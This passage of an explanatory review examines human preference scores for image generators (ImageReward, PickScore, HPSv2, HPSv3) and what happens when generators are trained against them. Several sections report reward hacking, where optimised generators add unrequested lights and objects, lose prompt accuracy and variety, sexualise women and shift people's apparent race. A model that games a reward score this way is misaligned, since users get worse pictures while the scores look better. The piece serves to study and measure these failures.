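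Pick-a-Pic had no such document. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and clicked the better one or a tie button. The app replaced the loser with a new picture, and the user chose again. Kirstain and colleagues had also tried showing four pictures, and two pictures without a tie button, but users were more engaged and agreed with each other more with two pictures and a tie button. Some people stayed on one prompt for a long time, so each comparison gets less weight in training the more often its prompt occurs.

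HPSv2's instructions do contain the often-cited rule that picture A should rank above picture B "even if Image (B) aligns better with the prompt", provided that A is more attractive and has better fidelity, or that B is badly distorted or blurred. Prompt alignment decides the ranking only when the two are about equally attractive. In one worked example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a picture in which the horns look like elf ears should rank above a blurry one with structural faults. The document also encourages personal preference, which gives raters some discretion, but it lacks ImageReward's exception for a picture that matches the prompt clearly better.

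HPSv3's raters had shorter instructions. They were to consider detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, choose the picture they preferred, and "not only consider the text and image correlation".

Kirstain and colleagues object to hired raters, who don't know what the prompt writer had in mind. Xu and colleagues object to web clicks, which are noisy and follow no consistent standard. Their disagreement is partly about whose preference counts. If the score should predict whether users will be happy with their own pictures, Pick-a-Pic asked the right people. A shared standard makes the labels more consistent, but then the researchers set the standard.

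### One pair, several labels

Suppose the prompt is "three foxes in the snow". Picture A is crisp and beautifully lit but has only two foxes. Picture B has three well-formed foxes, but the light is flat and the trees behind them are slightly blurred.

An ImageReward annotator could invoke the exception and put B first, because it clearly fits the prompt better and its faults are small. An HPSv2 annotator should put A first, because it is more attractive and sharper. On Pick-a-Pic, the result depends on the user. A parent making a card for three children would choose B, and someone who just likes foxes might choose A. A user who wanted both the third fox and the good light might choose a tie. Training counts a tie as half a win for each picture, which pulls their scores together.

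Under HPSv3's procedure, between nine and 19 people would vote on the foxes, and if they split, the pair would not enter the training data.

### Agreement and accuracy

Ma and colleagues tested the scores on each dataset's held-out pairs, measuring accuracy as the percentage of pairs in which the picture people preferred got the higher score. Plain CLIP, which measures only how well a picture matches the prompt, and the LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, are useful for comparison.

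| Test pairs from | CLIP | LAION predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 57.1 | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| HPSv3 | 48.6 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 |

Guessing scores 50%, except on Pick-a-Pic, where half-points for ties raise it to 56.8%. On that dataset, where raters judged images from their own prompts, CLIP beats chance but the LAION predictor doesn't. On HPSv2's pairs, the LAION predictor beats CLIP by almost 12 points. On HPSv3's pairs, whose raters were warned against relying on how well an image matched the prompt, CLIP does slightly worse than chance. The instructions should produce this pattern, but they may not be the only cause. HPSv2's test pairs include images from some very weak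 generators, and a model can rank an obviously flawed image lower without using the prompt.

Disagreement among raters limits how accurate any score can be, but that limit can be higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other. If 80% of raters prefer picture A, two random raters agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a model that always picks A matches a random rater 80% of the time. A model can therefore beat the agreement rate without having better judgement than people.

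Over a whole dataset, let d be the majority's share minus the minority's share for each pair. The average agreement between two raters is then (1 + average of d²)/2, and the best possible accuracy against one rater's choices is (1 + average of d)/2. If a is the agreement rate, the ceiling must lie between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

It is at the bottom of this range if raters are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, and at the top if they disagree to the same extent on every pair.

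Two of ImageReward's annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs in a sample of 40 prompts, which puts the highest accuracy a model could reach somewhere between 65% and 78%. ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% could be close to that limit or well below it. Xu and colleagues also report that a single annotator matched the annotators' majority only 53.9% of the time, which is strange because the majority should be easier to match than another annotator chosen at random.

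HPSv2 is slightly worse than one person at predicting a group's preferences. Ten raters ranked each test pair, and HPSv2 matched their averaged ranking 83.3% of the time, while a single rater matched it 85.0% of the time. Wu and colleagues also tuned the training settings on these same test pairs, which probably raised HPSv2's score. Individual raters agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, which puts the ceiling for predicting a single rater's choices between 78% and 87%, but that ceiling doesn't apply to predicting the averaged ranking.

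The average also hides large differences between pairs of models. Raters agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with those from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with version 1.4. The second comparison is closer to what happens in training, where a score has to rank pictures from a single model.

Kirstain et al. had their friends and colleagues predict which images users preferred. Their accuracy was 68.0% and PickScore's was 70.5%, so Kirstain et al. call PickScore superhuman. They explain that the friends and colleagues didn't know what the original users had wanted, so the model wasn't compared with the users themselves. The test also has only 500 pairs, so chance could account for the 2.5-point gap.

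An experiment by Ma and colleagues is the best evidence that label noise or real disagreement limits these scores. They trained HPSv3's much larger model on each of the 2023 datasets separately. It reached 65.5% on ImageReward's test, 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic's and 82.3% on HPSv2's, all within about a point of the original scores, so a better base model hardly helped without new data.

### ReFL: the metric as a target

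Xu and colleagues proposed ImageReward as a metric for comparing generators. In the same paper, they presented Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), which trains a generator to raise its ImageReward score.

ImageReward's scores become reliable only about 30 steps into the 40-step noise-removal process, so ReFL runs the generator from pure noise to a randomly chosen step among the last ten. At that step the generator directly estimates the finished picture, and ImageReward scores the estimate. ReFL then calculates how a small change to each of the generator's weights in that step would alter the score, and adjusts the weights to raise it. Training became unstable when Xu and colleagues always used the final step.

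To prevent over-optimisation, they mixed in ordinary training on 625,000 LAION images selected by aesthetic score. The subset scoring at least 6.5 on Schuhmann's predictor is the same size. If it is the same subset, the contractors' preferences changed the generator, and the taste of LAION's volunteers and photographers limited that change.

On real users' prompts, human evaluators preferred ReFL's pictures 58.8% of the time to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. This is a real gain that doesn't depend on the reward model's score, but it still depends on the criteria, because the evaluators ranked pictures by the same procedure as the annotators who had produced the training data.

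Another of their experiments shows how a reward model's score overstates the quality of the pictures it is used to select. They generated 64 pictures per prompt and used either PickScore or ImageReward to choose the best.

| Pictures | Average ImageReward score | Preferred to the original by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| original model | 0.11 | – |
| best of 64 by PickScore | 0.70 | 72.2% |
| best of 64 by ImageReward | 1.34 | 73.3% |

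ImageReward's selection improved on the original twice as much as PickScore's when scored by ImageReward itself, but people saw almost no difference between the two selections. Xu and colleagues concede that a single reward model cannot represent the variety of human taste, and suggest training several and limiting the use of any one.

### How HPSv3 handles disagreement

The older scores assign each picture one number. HPSv3 predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats the score as a random draw from a bell curve with those values. The probability that people prefer picture A to picture B is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over all possible draws for both pictures. If A's mean is 2 points higher, this probability is 88% when both standard deviations are zero and about 73% when both are 2. Training can therefore raise σ for pictures whose labels are hard to predict, which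 makes the predictions less confident.

This helped most on Pick-a-Pic's pairs, where it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8%. On HPSv3's own pairs the gain was only 0.6 points.

Neither σ nor the gap between two scores shows whether raters are all nearly indifferent or split into two groups with opposite tastes. A bell curve has one peak, so it cannot represent the ratings of a picture that half the raters love and the other half hate.

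Much of the disagreement is also gone before training starts. Each new pair had nine to 19 votes, but training uses only the winner, and only if the confidence in it was at least 95%. Confidence can differ from the share of votes. In one published example, eight votes out of nine (89%) gave a confidence of 98%.

Such a filter can have a large effect. In the earlier case, 60% of raters prefer glossy pictures and 40% prefer grainy ones. If a pair survives only when at least eight of nine randomly chosen raters agree, about 7% of pairs survive, and the glossy picture wins 95% of those. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the surviving pairs would learn a gap of 2.9 instead of 0.405. For a generator trained on the score, that is like dividing the penalty weight β by seven. The filter removes minority preferences along with careless votes.

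In HPSv3 this applies to the newly annotated pairs, which are at most 43% of the training data. Each of the 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic records one user's choice. Pick-a-Pic kept an anonymous identifier for each user, so later researchers can separate people's tastes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to the choices of each of the 631 users with the most comparisons, then tests it on 50 held-out pairs per user. Nobody can repeat this with HPSv2's data, because Wu and colleagues did not record which rater made which choice.

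## Training image generators against preference scores

ReFL, the method Xu and colleagues used with ImageReward, needs access to the reward model's internals, while group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs only the model's scores. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO for language models in 2024, and two 2025 methods, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, apply it to image generators.

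### One GRPO update

Take the prompt "three foxes in the snow" again. An update goes like this:

1. The generator makes a group of pictures for the prompt, each from different random noise. Here the group has four pictures. The researchers behind *HPSv3++* (2026), an extension of HPSv3, used eight.

2. The reward model scores each finished picture. Suppose the scores are 15, 9, 9 and 7.

3. Each picture gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, so the advantages are 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.

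4. Training makes the noise-removal steps that led to the first picture more likely and those that led to the other three less likely, in proportion to their advantages. A clipping rule keeps the change small. Once a step's probability has moved by a set fraction, moving it further in the same direction earns nothing. Some runs also subtract a KL penalty.

5. The changed generator makes new groups of pictures, and the cycle repeats.

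Step 4 works only if the noise removal is partly random. Flow models, a newer type of generator, normally follow a fixed path from noise to picture, so Flow-GRPO adds randomness to that path. DanceGRPO, by Xue and colleagues, works with both flow models and older diffusion models, and also trains video generators.

Each picture's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. Scores of 10.5, 9.9, 9.9 and 9.7 would produce the same four advantages, although they are much closer together. If all four pictures are bad, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage. If training makes the pictures more alike, the standard deviation of their scores shrinks, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences, including those caused by the reward model's mistakes.

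### Why optimisation finds a score's errors

Suppose a picture's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 pictures has an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

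Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each accounts for half of the chosen picture's score of 2.5. The picture's expected quality is therefore about 1.25, which is better than a typical picture's but only half the advantage its score indicates.

In this example, more selection keeps helping, though half the apparent gain is always error. Training can do worse than selection because a real reward model's errors depend on what is in the picture. If the model overrates glowing lights, best-of-16 will sometimes pick a picture that happens to have them, but a generator trained on the same score can learn to add them to everything.

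Gao, Schulman and Hilton first posted early measurements of over-optimisation in language models in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human raters. Later researchers found the same rise and fall in image generators. *HPSv3++* reports one run in which FLUX.1-dev, an openly available flow model, was trained on HPSv3 scores without a KL penalty. GenEval, in the last row, automatically tests whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions.

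| Training step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.291 | 0.302 | 0.314 | 0.324 | 0.329 |
| LAION predictor | 6.00 | 6.10 | 6.16 | 6.24 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GenEval | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.880 | 0.870 | 0.825 |

GenEval peaked at step 200, while the other two scores kept rising until training ended. A developer who watched only those two scores would have kept the final version, which followed prompts less well than the model did before this training.

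Tests by Su and colleagues suggest one reason. They gave reward models a picture with one correct and one incorrect description and checked which got the higher score. On a test of object positions, HPSv2 was right 50.0% of the time, the same as guessing. On a counting test, PickScore was right 52.8% of the time. HPSv3 did better, with 86% on positions and 63% on counting, but a general vision-language model reached 97% and 71%. Training against a reward model that can't count objects does little to make a generator draw the right number of them.

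To keep the reward model from relying on looks, Su and colleagues add training pairs that show one picture with two different prompts. The picture is the same in both, so the model has to learn which prompt fits. Generators trained on the resulting score improved by an average of 5.5% on GenEval.

### Four scores, one generator

Ma and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DanceGRPO once each with ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 as the reward. Every run used the same default settings and 300 rounds of training. They report that training on any of the four scores made the pictures more attractive, but that training on HPSv2 also added meaningless accessories, unrequested objects and decorative spots of light. Training on HPSv3 gave more natural colours, smoother lighting and fewer such additions.

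This is weak evidence for ranking the scores. Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, judged the results themselves from example pictures for ten prompts, with no measurements or outside raters. The generators also may not have changed equally over the same number of training rounds, and one that changed less would show fewer oddities for that reason alone.

Ma and colleagues praise HPSv3's pictures for "greater realism", but seven of the ten prompts ask for an illustration, a painting or a render, such as an oil painting of a pig wizard. They brought the criterion of realism to the comparison themselves. The added lights and objects are a better sign of reward hacking, since no prompt asked for them.

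### Lost variety and the KL penalty

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues measured how much variety generators lose in training. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DreamSim and CLIP diversity measure how much the pictures differ from each other. Recall is roughly the share of the original model's range that the trained model still covers, and the Vendi score estimates how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains. DRIFT is Liu and colleagues' own method.

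| Training | PickScore | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall | Vendi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 79 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 37 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 44 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 45 |

GRPO halved the effective number of distinct pictures. The newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium lost about as much, falling from 73 to 36.

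Depending on the measure, the run with a KL penalty kept between 0% and 16% of the variety that plain GRPO destroyed. A larger penalty would keep more, but Liu and colleagues identify a flaw in how the penalty works during training. Once the generator stops making grainy pictures, none appear in the groups it samples, so nothing pushes it back towards them.

DRIFT changes training in three ways. It makes twice as many pictures as it needs and keeps a cluster of similar ones, so that an outlier with an extreme score can't dominate the update. It adds random noise to the prompt's embedding. It also gives each picture a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. Because noisy, low-quality pictures tend to differ most, generators could hack this bonus too, so Liu and colleagues cap it.

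Liu and colleagues measure the bonus with DreamSim, so they also included three other measures of variety. DRIFT recovered about half of the variety that GRPO lost as measured by DreamSim, but only 12% to 20% on the other three. Its recall and Vendi scores are barely above those of the KL-penalised run, although its PickScore is much higher. Since PickScore was the reward, the 0.92 figure doesn't establish that people would like the pictures more.

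### Scores that fall behind their generators

Generators change, through new releases and through training, while a published reward model stays the same. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), argue that older scores mark down richly detailed pictures. Their explanation starts from CLIP, whose score they treat as roughly

information shared by picture and prompt / √(information in picture × information in prompt)

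If a prompt contains 4 units of information and a plain picture shows only those 4, the picture scores 4/√(4 × 4), or 1. A detailed picture that shows the same 4 units plus 12 more scores 4/√(16 × 4), or 0.5, although it leaves out nothing the prompt asked for. ImageReward and PickScore build on models trained to match pictures with captions, so Ba and colleagues expect them to share this fault.

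To test this, they had a language model write more elaborate versions of short prompts, then used the same generator to make pictures from both. The average ImageReward score fell clearly, from 0.955 with the short prompts to 0.914 with the elaborate ones. PickScore and HPSv2 fell only slightly, from 22.03 to 22.01 and from 0.277 to 0.276, while the LAION predictor's score rose.

Ba and colleagues' larger test set doesn't settle the question. PickScore and HPSv2 scored the elaborate picture higher in 75% and 72% of its pairs, but the other picture in each pair came from Pick-a-Pic's older generators. Nobody voted on these pairs. Ba and colleagues labelled the elaborate picture as better by definition, so their own reward model's 100% score shows only that it had learned their rule.

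*HPSv3++* measures how much HPSv3's scores vary among pictures for the same prompt. The average standard deviation was 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes the kind of pictures HPSv3 was trained on, and 2.79 for the newer Qwen-Image. During one training run, the standard deviation fell from 1.07 to 0.82. The researchers interpret the smaller spread to mean that HPSv3 is less able to tell good pictures from bad. But they also say that pictures become more alike during training, and similar pictures should get similar scores.

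Their solution begins with new human labels. They generated six pictures with Qwen-Image for each of about 185,000 prompts, and annotators chose the best and the worst, once for match to the prompt and once for aesthetics. The instructions for aesthetics list faults such as over-smoothed skin and an obvious AI look.

The researchers then gave the reward model an estimate of the generator's ability and the stage of training, and trained it to spread its scores more widely at later stages. Changing only the stage, on the same pictures, raised the standard deviation of its scores for SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, from 1.24 to 1.60. GRPO usually divides scores by each group's standard deviation, which cancels a uniform stretch of this kind, so wider scores help only if they also rank the pictures better.

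There is some evidence that reward models that better predict people's choices also work better for training. HPSv3++ predicted people's choices on HPSv3's test pairs 86.7% of the time, against 76.9% for HPSv3. When FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv3++, its score on GenEval, which measures how well pictures fit their prompts, was still 0.903 at step 500, whereas with HPSv3 it had fallen to 0.825. But CLIPScore, another measure of prompt fit, fell further with HPSv3++, from 0.271 to 0.246, than with HPSv3, which lowered it to 0.263. On SDXL, GenEval fell with both rewards, from 0.869 to 0.831 with HPSv3++ and to 0.803 with HPSv3.

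The old score, HPSv3, also influenced the new one. The researchers threw out a human label when both HPSv3 and a general AI judge disagreed with it, which removed about 34% of the labels for prompt match and 29% of those for aesthetics. Many of these labels were probably mistakes. Others may have been right where HPSv3 was wrong, and those are the most useful for retraining. The new dataset's test pairs went through the same filter, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of how well the new score handles choices that both machines got wrong.

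### Circular evaluation

When a generator is trained on a score, a rise in that score shows that the training method works, but not that the pictures are better. Reporting a different score helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first.

The best-of-16 example makes this precise. Suppose a second reward model scores the chosen picture, its errors are as large as the first one's, and the correlation between them is ρ. Its expected score is

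1.25 + 1.25ρ

The second score averages 1.25, the true gain, when its errors are unrelated to the first score's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it averages 2.25 and appears to confirm almost all of the first score's exaggerated 2.5.

Several image scores share a base model or training data, so they may well share errors. For example, HPSv3 was trained partly on HPSv2's data, so the rise in FLUX.1-dev's HPSv2 score after training against HPSv3 is weak evidence that its images improved.

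Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*, trained Stable Diffusion 3 on CLIPScore. CLIPScore rose from 29.4 to 32.9, HPSv2 from 27.7 to 30.6 and ImageReward from 0.13 to 1.20. Fan and colleagues call HPSv2 and ImageReward "unseen human preference models" and conclude that the improvement matches human preferences. Training used neither score, but HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP and ImageReward comes from a similar caption-matching model. The results show that the gain isn't specific to CLIPScore, but the study would have needed human ratings to show that people prefer the new images.

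Their diversity score fell from 4.77 to 2.77, a 42% drop that they describe as "slightly lower". In a version without the term that keeps the generator near its starting point, the ImageReward score rose to 0.91 while the HPSv2 score didn't change. If they had reported only one of these two scores, that version would have looked either much better than the original or no better, depending on which score they chose.

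Ba and colleagues provide a fuller comparison. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on one score at a time and reported all the others.

| Trained on | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore | LAION predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.955 | 0.277 | 22.03 | 6.56 |
| ImageReward | 1.056 | 0.279 | 22.02 | 6.57 |
| HPSv2 | 1.065 | 0.282 | 22.00 | 6.59 |
| PickScore | 1.106 | 0.277 | 22.72 | 6.92 |

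Training on HPSv2 raised ImageReward and slightly lowered PickScore. Training on PickScore gave the best result on three of the four scores, including ImageReward, where it beat training on ImageReward itself. But it also caused problems that an average of the four scores would not have revealed. Ba and colleagues saw distorted colours and styles in the PickScore-trained model's pictures, and its result on GenEval's colour questions fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

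### Combining several scores

Using several reward models, as Xu and colleagues propose, helps more when the models make different errors. In the best-of-16 example, averaging four scores with unrelated errors raises the chosen picture's expected quality from 1.25 to 1.58, compared with 1.77 for a perfect score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scores raises it only to 1.39, and adding more scores cannot raise it above 1.44. Adding closely related models to an ensemble is therefore a poor substitute for training on different data.

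Ba and colleagues trained an image generator on the product of two scores they had developed, one for whether the picture contains what the prompt asks for and one based only on the picture. Human judges preferred this generator to the untrained one 67.3% of the time, and preferred a generator trained on the picture-only score to the untrained one 70.9% of the time. Against a generator trained on PickScore, they preferred the combined-score generator 71.4% of the time and the picture-only generator 61.7% of the time. These results don't show that combining the scores was better overall. Developers who combine scores also have to decide how, and multiplying them lets a very low score on one criterion cancel a high score on the other.

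### Asking people again

Ba and colleagues got those percentages from ten annotators, who compared pictures for 300 prompts, judging both how well they matched the prompt and how they looked. The generator trained on the prompt-matching score alone won 56.2% of comparisons with the untrained one. These gains are about the same size as ReFL's and the Arena gain Ban and colleagues reported, which is equivalent to winning about 60% of votes on the usual Elo scale.

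The human study in *HPSv3++* is harder to interpret. Across 100 prompts, twelve annotators preferred Qwen-Image trained against HPSv3++ to the same model trained against HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons. They didn't see images from the original model, so the study can't show whether either kind of training improved it. The researchers used aggressive training settings, which they say make reward hacking more likely with both scores, and found the visual differences less obvious at milder settings. Some of the preference for HPSv3++ may therefore come from training against HPSv3 damaging the model more.

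Ma and colleagues also used human judges, but to test selection rather than training. For each prompt, they used a score to choose the best of four generators and then to pick the best picture over several rounds of refinement. On 100 prompts, judges preferred the pictures chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time. This supports using HPSv3 to judge finished pictures, but training a generator on it would create far more opportunities for its errors to appear.

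Fresh human votes avoid the reward model's mistakes, but the results still depend on what voters are asked. Ba and colleagues and HPSv3++ both asked voters to make a single choice based on fit to the prompt and visual quality together, so if a prompt called for three foxes, a handsome picture of two could still beat a plainer picture of three. Comparing one picture from each generator also can't detect diversity collapse. A generator that produced the same excellent picture every time it was given a prompt would win these comparisons, and voters would notice the repetition only if they saw several of its pictures side by side.

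## What reward optimisation does to the people in images

Diversity measures such as the Vendi score don't show who appears in the pictures. Liu and colleagues noticed that generators trained on PickScore kept drawing subjects that looked alike, but didn't measure race or gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues measured both in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They first optimised pictures for higher reward scores and recorded how the people in them changed, then compared the scores of matched pictures of different people. Their labels describe how software classified a person's appearance, since a generated person has no actual race or gender.

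### Adjusting the noise

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, raise a reward model's score by adjusting the generator's starting noise instead of training the generator. Their method makes a picture, calculates how a small change to each number in the noise would alter the score, moves the noise in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

new noise = old noise + η × gradient of (λ × score + K)

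Here η sets the size of each step and λ the weight of the score. K keeps the noise realistic. If the noise consists of d numbers and r is the length of the vector they form, then

K = (d − 1) log r − r²/2

which is largest at r = √(d − 1), about the length of ordinary random noise. K depends only on the vector's length, not its direction. It therefore doesn't hold the noise near its starting point, and the final picture can show a different person.

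ReNO works with generators that make a picture in a single step, because running the calculation back through dozens of noise-removal steps is slow and unstable. It takes 20 to 50 seconds per picture. Crowd workers preferred its pictures to those of the unaided generator, SD-Turbo, in up to 77% of comparisons. ReNO doesn't change the generator, so, like best-of-n, it can only find pictures the generator could already make, though it uses a guided search instead of random draws.

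Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to adjust the noise in SD-Turbo and two other one-step generators, raising one score at a time. Changing the noise can change the person in the picture whichever score is used, and image generators already tend to draw certain groups when the prompt doesn't specify one. To measure how much change comes from these effects alone, the researchers added a baseline score that was not learned from data and depends only on the amount of fine detail in the picture. If a reward model's learned preferences matter, raising its score should change people more than raising the baseline does. The main text describes the baseline as rewarding fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards its absence. Either way, the baseline doesn't draw on any rater's choices, though the researchers grant that it could still favour some kinds of appearance.

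### Sexualised pictures

The first set of prompts combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". A classifier sorted the pictures into four levels of sexual or otherwise unsafe content, and anything above the lowest level, "neutral", counted as unsafe.

Raising PickScore increased the share of unsafe pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The largest increase for any generator was 25 points. The published examples show people losing clothes and adopting sexual poses. ImageReward and the LAION predictor produced similar gaps between women and men on SD-Turbo, but PickScore had the largest effect overall.

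Such a classifier may flag women's bodies more readily than men's, so the researchers also measured bare skin, excluding the face, as a share of the visible person. With PickScore, that share rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects, so the gap doesn't depend only on the classifier's criteria for unsafe images.

### People who change race

The prompts in the second experiment named only an occupation and a setting, such as a doctor working in a hospital. To start from pictures of people from different groups, the researchers first made reference pictures, such as one of an Asian female doctor. They then searched for noise from which each generator would produce a similar person without race or gender in the prompt, and ran ReNO from that noise.

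They used CLIP to compare each picture with photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender, and gave it the label of the closest group. The table shows how often the labels changed. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and the number of pictures in each group. Before optimisation, 62% of the pictures were labelled White.

| Score raised | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | Female to male | White share afterwards |
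| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv2 | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 16.2% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 38.6% | 90% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 67% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% | 54% |
| LAION predictor | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 8.3% | 44% |
| no-data baseline | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 8.8% | 61% |

When ReNO was used to raise the HPSv2 or ImageReward score, more than 80% of Black subjects became White, against about 10% with the baseline. When the researchers ran ReNO in reverse to lower these scores, between 21% and 24% of Black subjects still became White. Large movements of the noise therefore explain some of the change, but most of it depends on whether the score is raised or lowered. Lowering HPSv2 also gave 31% of White subjects another label, compared with 5% for the baseline.

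According to the paper's abstract, reward models "collapse demographic diversity". The table supports this for HPSv2 and ImageReward, but the White share fell with PickScore and the LAION predictor. More Black subjects became White when the researchers lowered PickScore (21%) than when they raised it (8%).

The labels are the weakest part of this experiment. An even split of the 1,800 starting pictures would have put 450 in each group, but CLIP labelled 1,114 of them White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino. Either the search for noise often failed or CLIP labelled too many people White. Even with the baseline, the label changed from Latino to White for a third of Latino subjects, so the Latino label is particularly unstable. The researchers had tried measuring skin tone instead, but lighting affected it too much. They don't report having people check the CLIP labels.

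HPSv2 is a version of CLIP, so raising an image's HPSv2 score might shift its CLIP scores more than it changes how the person in the image looks. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ImageReward is built on a different model, BLIP, and gave nearly the same result.

The audit also optimised more aggressively than Eyring and colleagues recommend. It ran 100 steps on a single score, while they ran 50 steps on four scores combined, partly to limit reward hacking. Under their settings, images made from different noise became less alike, with average similarity on SD-Turbo falling from 0.77 to 0.71. That figure measures similarity across the whole image, including background and composition, so the people could still have become more alike. The audit's figures are best read as a stress test of each score. Comparisons between scores are less certain, because the preset weights don't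 guarantee that every score moves the noise equally far.

### Scoring matched pictures

For the second part of the audit, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored existing pictures without changing them. They used three collections of matched pictures, in which versions of the same face or scene differ mainly in the person's race or gender. The prompts paired with them named occupations or traits, such as "a photo of a dishonest person". After rescaling the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the researchers fitted this regression for each prompt:

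score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

β₂ is the average score for women minus the average for men. If it were 0.5 for "nurse", pictures of women would score half a standard deviation higher with that prompt. β₃ captures combinations, such as a gap between men and women that is wider among Black subjects than among White ones. If the versions are equally good pictures and the score measures only quality, β₁, β₂ and β₃ should all be close to zero. In practice the versions also differ in small ways, such as earrings, facial hair and background details, which could affect the score too.

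HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest, with White men above White women, and Asian subjects lowest. The order was the same for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so these scores favour pictures of White people regardless of the prompt. This fits the ReNO results, in which Asian subjects became White even more often than Black subjects did.

By contrast, VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to estimate how well a picture matches a text, ranked White subjects highest for flattering prompts but much lower for unflattering ones. That pattern looks more like a stereotype about character. CLIP generally ranked Black subjects last, though the differences between groups were smaller for both CLIP and PickScore.

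On average, 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest score differences between men and women were occupations. Scores tended to be higher for women in jobs that mostly women hold in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and higher for men in jobs that mostly men hold. The paper's text gives no measure of how strong this correlation is. Men also scored higher in a substantial number of majority-female jobs, but women did not do the same in majority-male jobs.

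These gaps were widest in CausalFace, a collection of faces, and narrower in a collection where uniforms and workplaces also indicate the job. When a picture shows only a face, gender is one of the few clues to whether someone is a nurse, so it will affect a score that estimates how well picture and prompt match. Uniforms and surroundings may keep the bias small when the score is only used to judge finished pictures. But when a generative model is trained to raise the score, even a small gap can have a large effect, as with the 60/40 split between glossy and grainy pictures.

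### Pictures, raters or base model

A reward model could pick up these patterns from the prompts and pictures in its preference data, from the raters' choices, or from the base model its developers started with. The audit tests finished scores, so it can't separate the influence of the pictures from that of the raters, but it does provide more evidence about the base model.

CLIP had no training on preference data, yet raising its score turned about a third of Black subjects White and a quarter of female subjects male. Since web captions often don't mention that a person is White, CLIP may associate a plain "doctor" with White doctors. But PickScore and HPSv2 both started from the same version of CLIP and had very different effects on Black subjects, so that difference must come from the preference data and training, or from how strongly ReNO optimised each score. Weak optimisation is a poor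 explanation for PickScore's result, because the same settings changed people's clothing a lot.

PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, contained pornography, sexualised pictures of women, girls and children, and child sexual abuse material. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* after drawing ten random samples of 1,000 entries and using an object detector to list what the winning pictures showed. Some of the prompts had not asked for anything sexual, such as "Japanese redhead woman", which produced a nude.

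The dataset's makers had filtered it with an unpublished keyword list, and such a list can miss a sexual picture made from a harmless prompt. They took the dataset offline after the researchers reported the findings to them.

This material could plausibly explain PickScore's effect, but the 2024 audit doesn't establish this. The researchers examined only the winning picture from each pair, or a randomly chosen one when there was a tie. If both pictures in a pair were nude, the user's choice doesn't show whether they wanted nudity. To find out whether users preferred sexual pictures, the researchers would need to count how often a sexual picture beat a non-sexual one for the same prompt.

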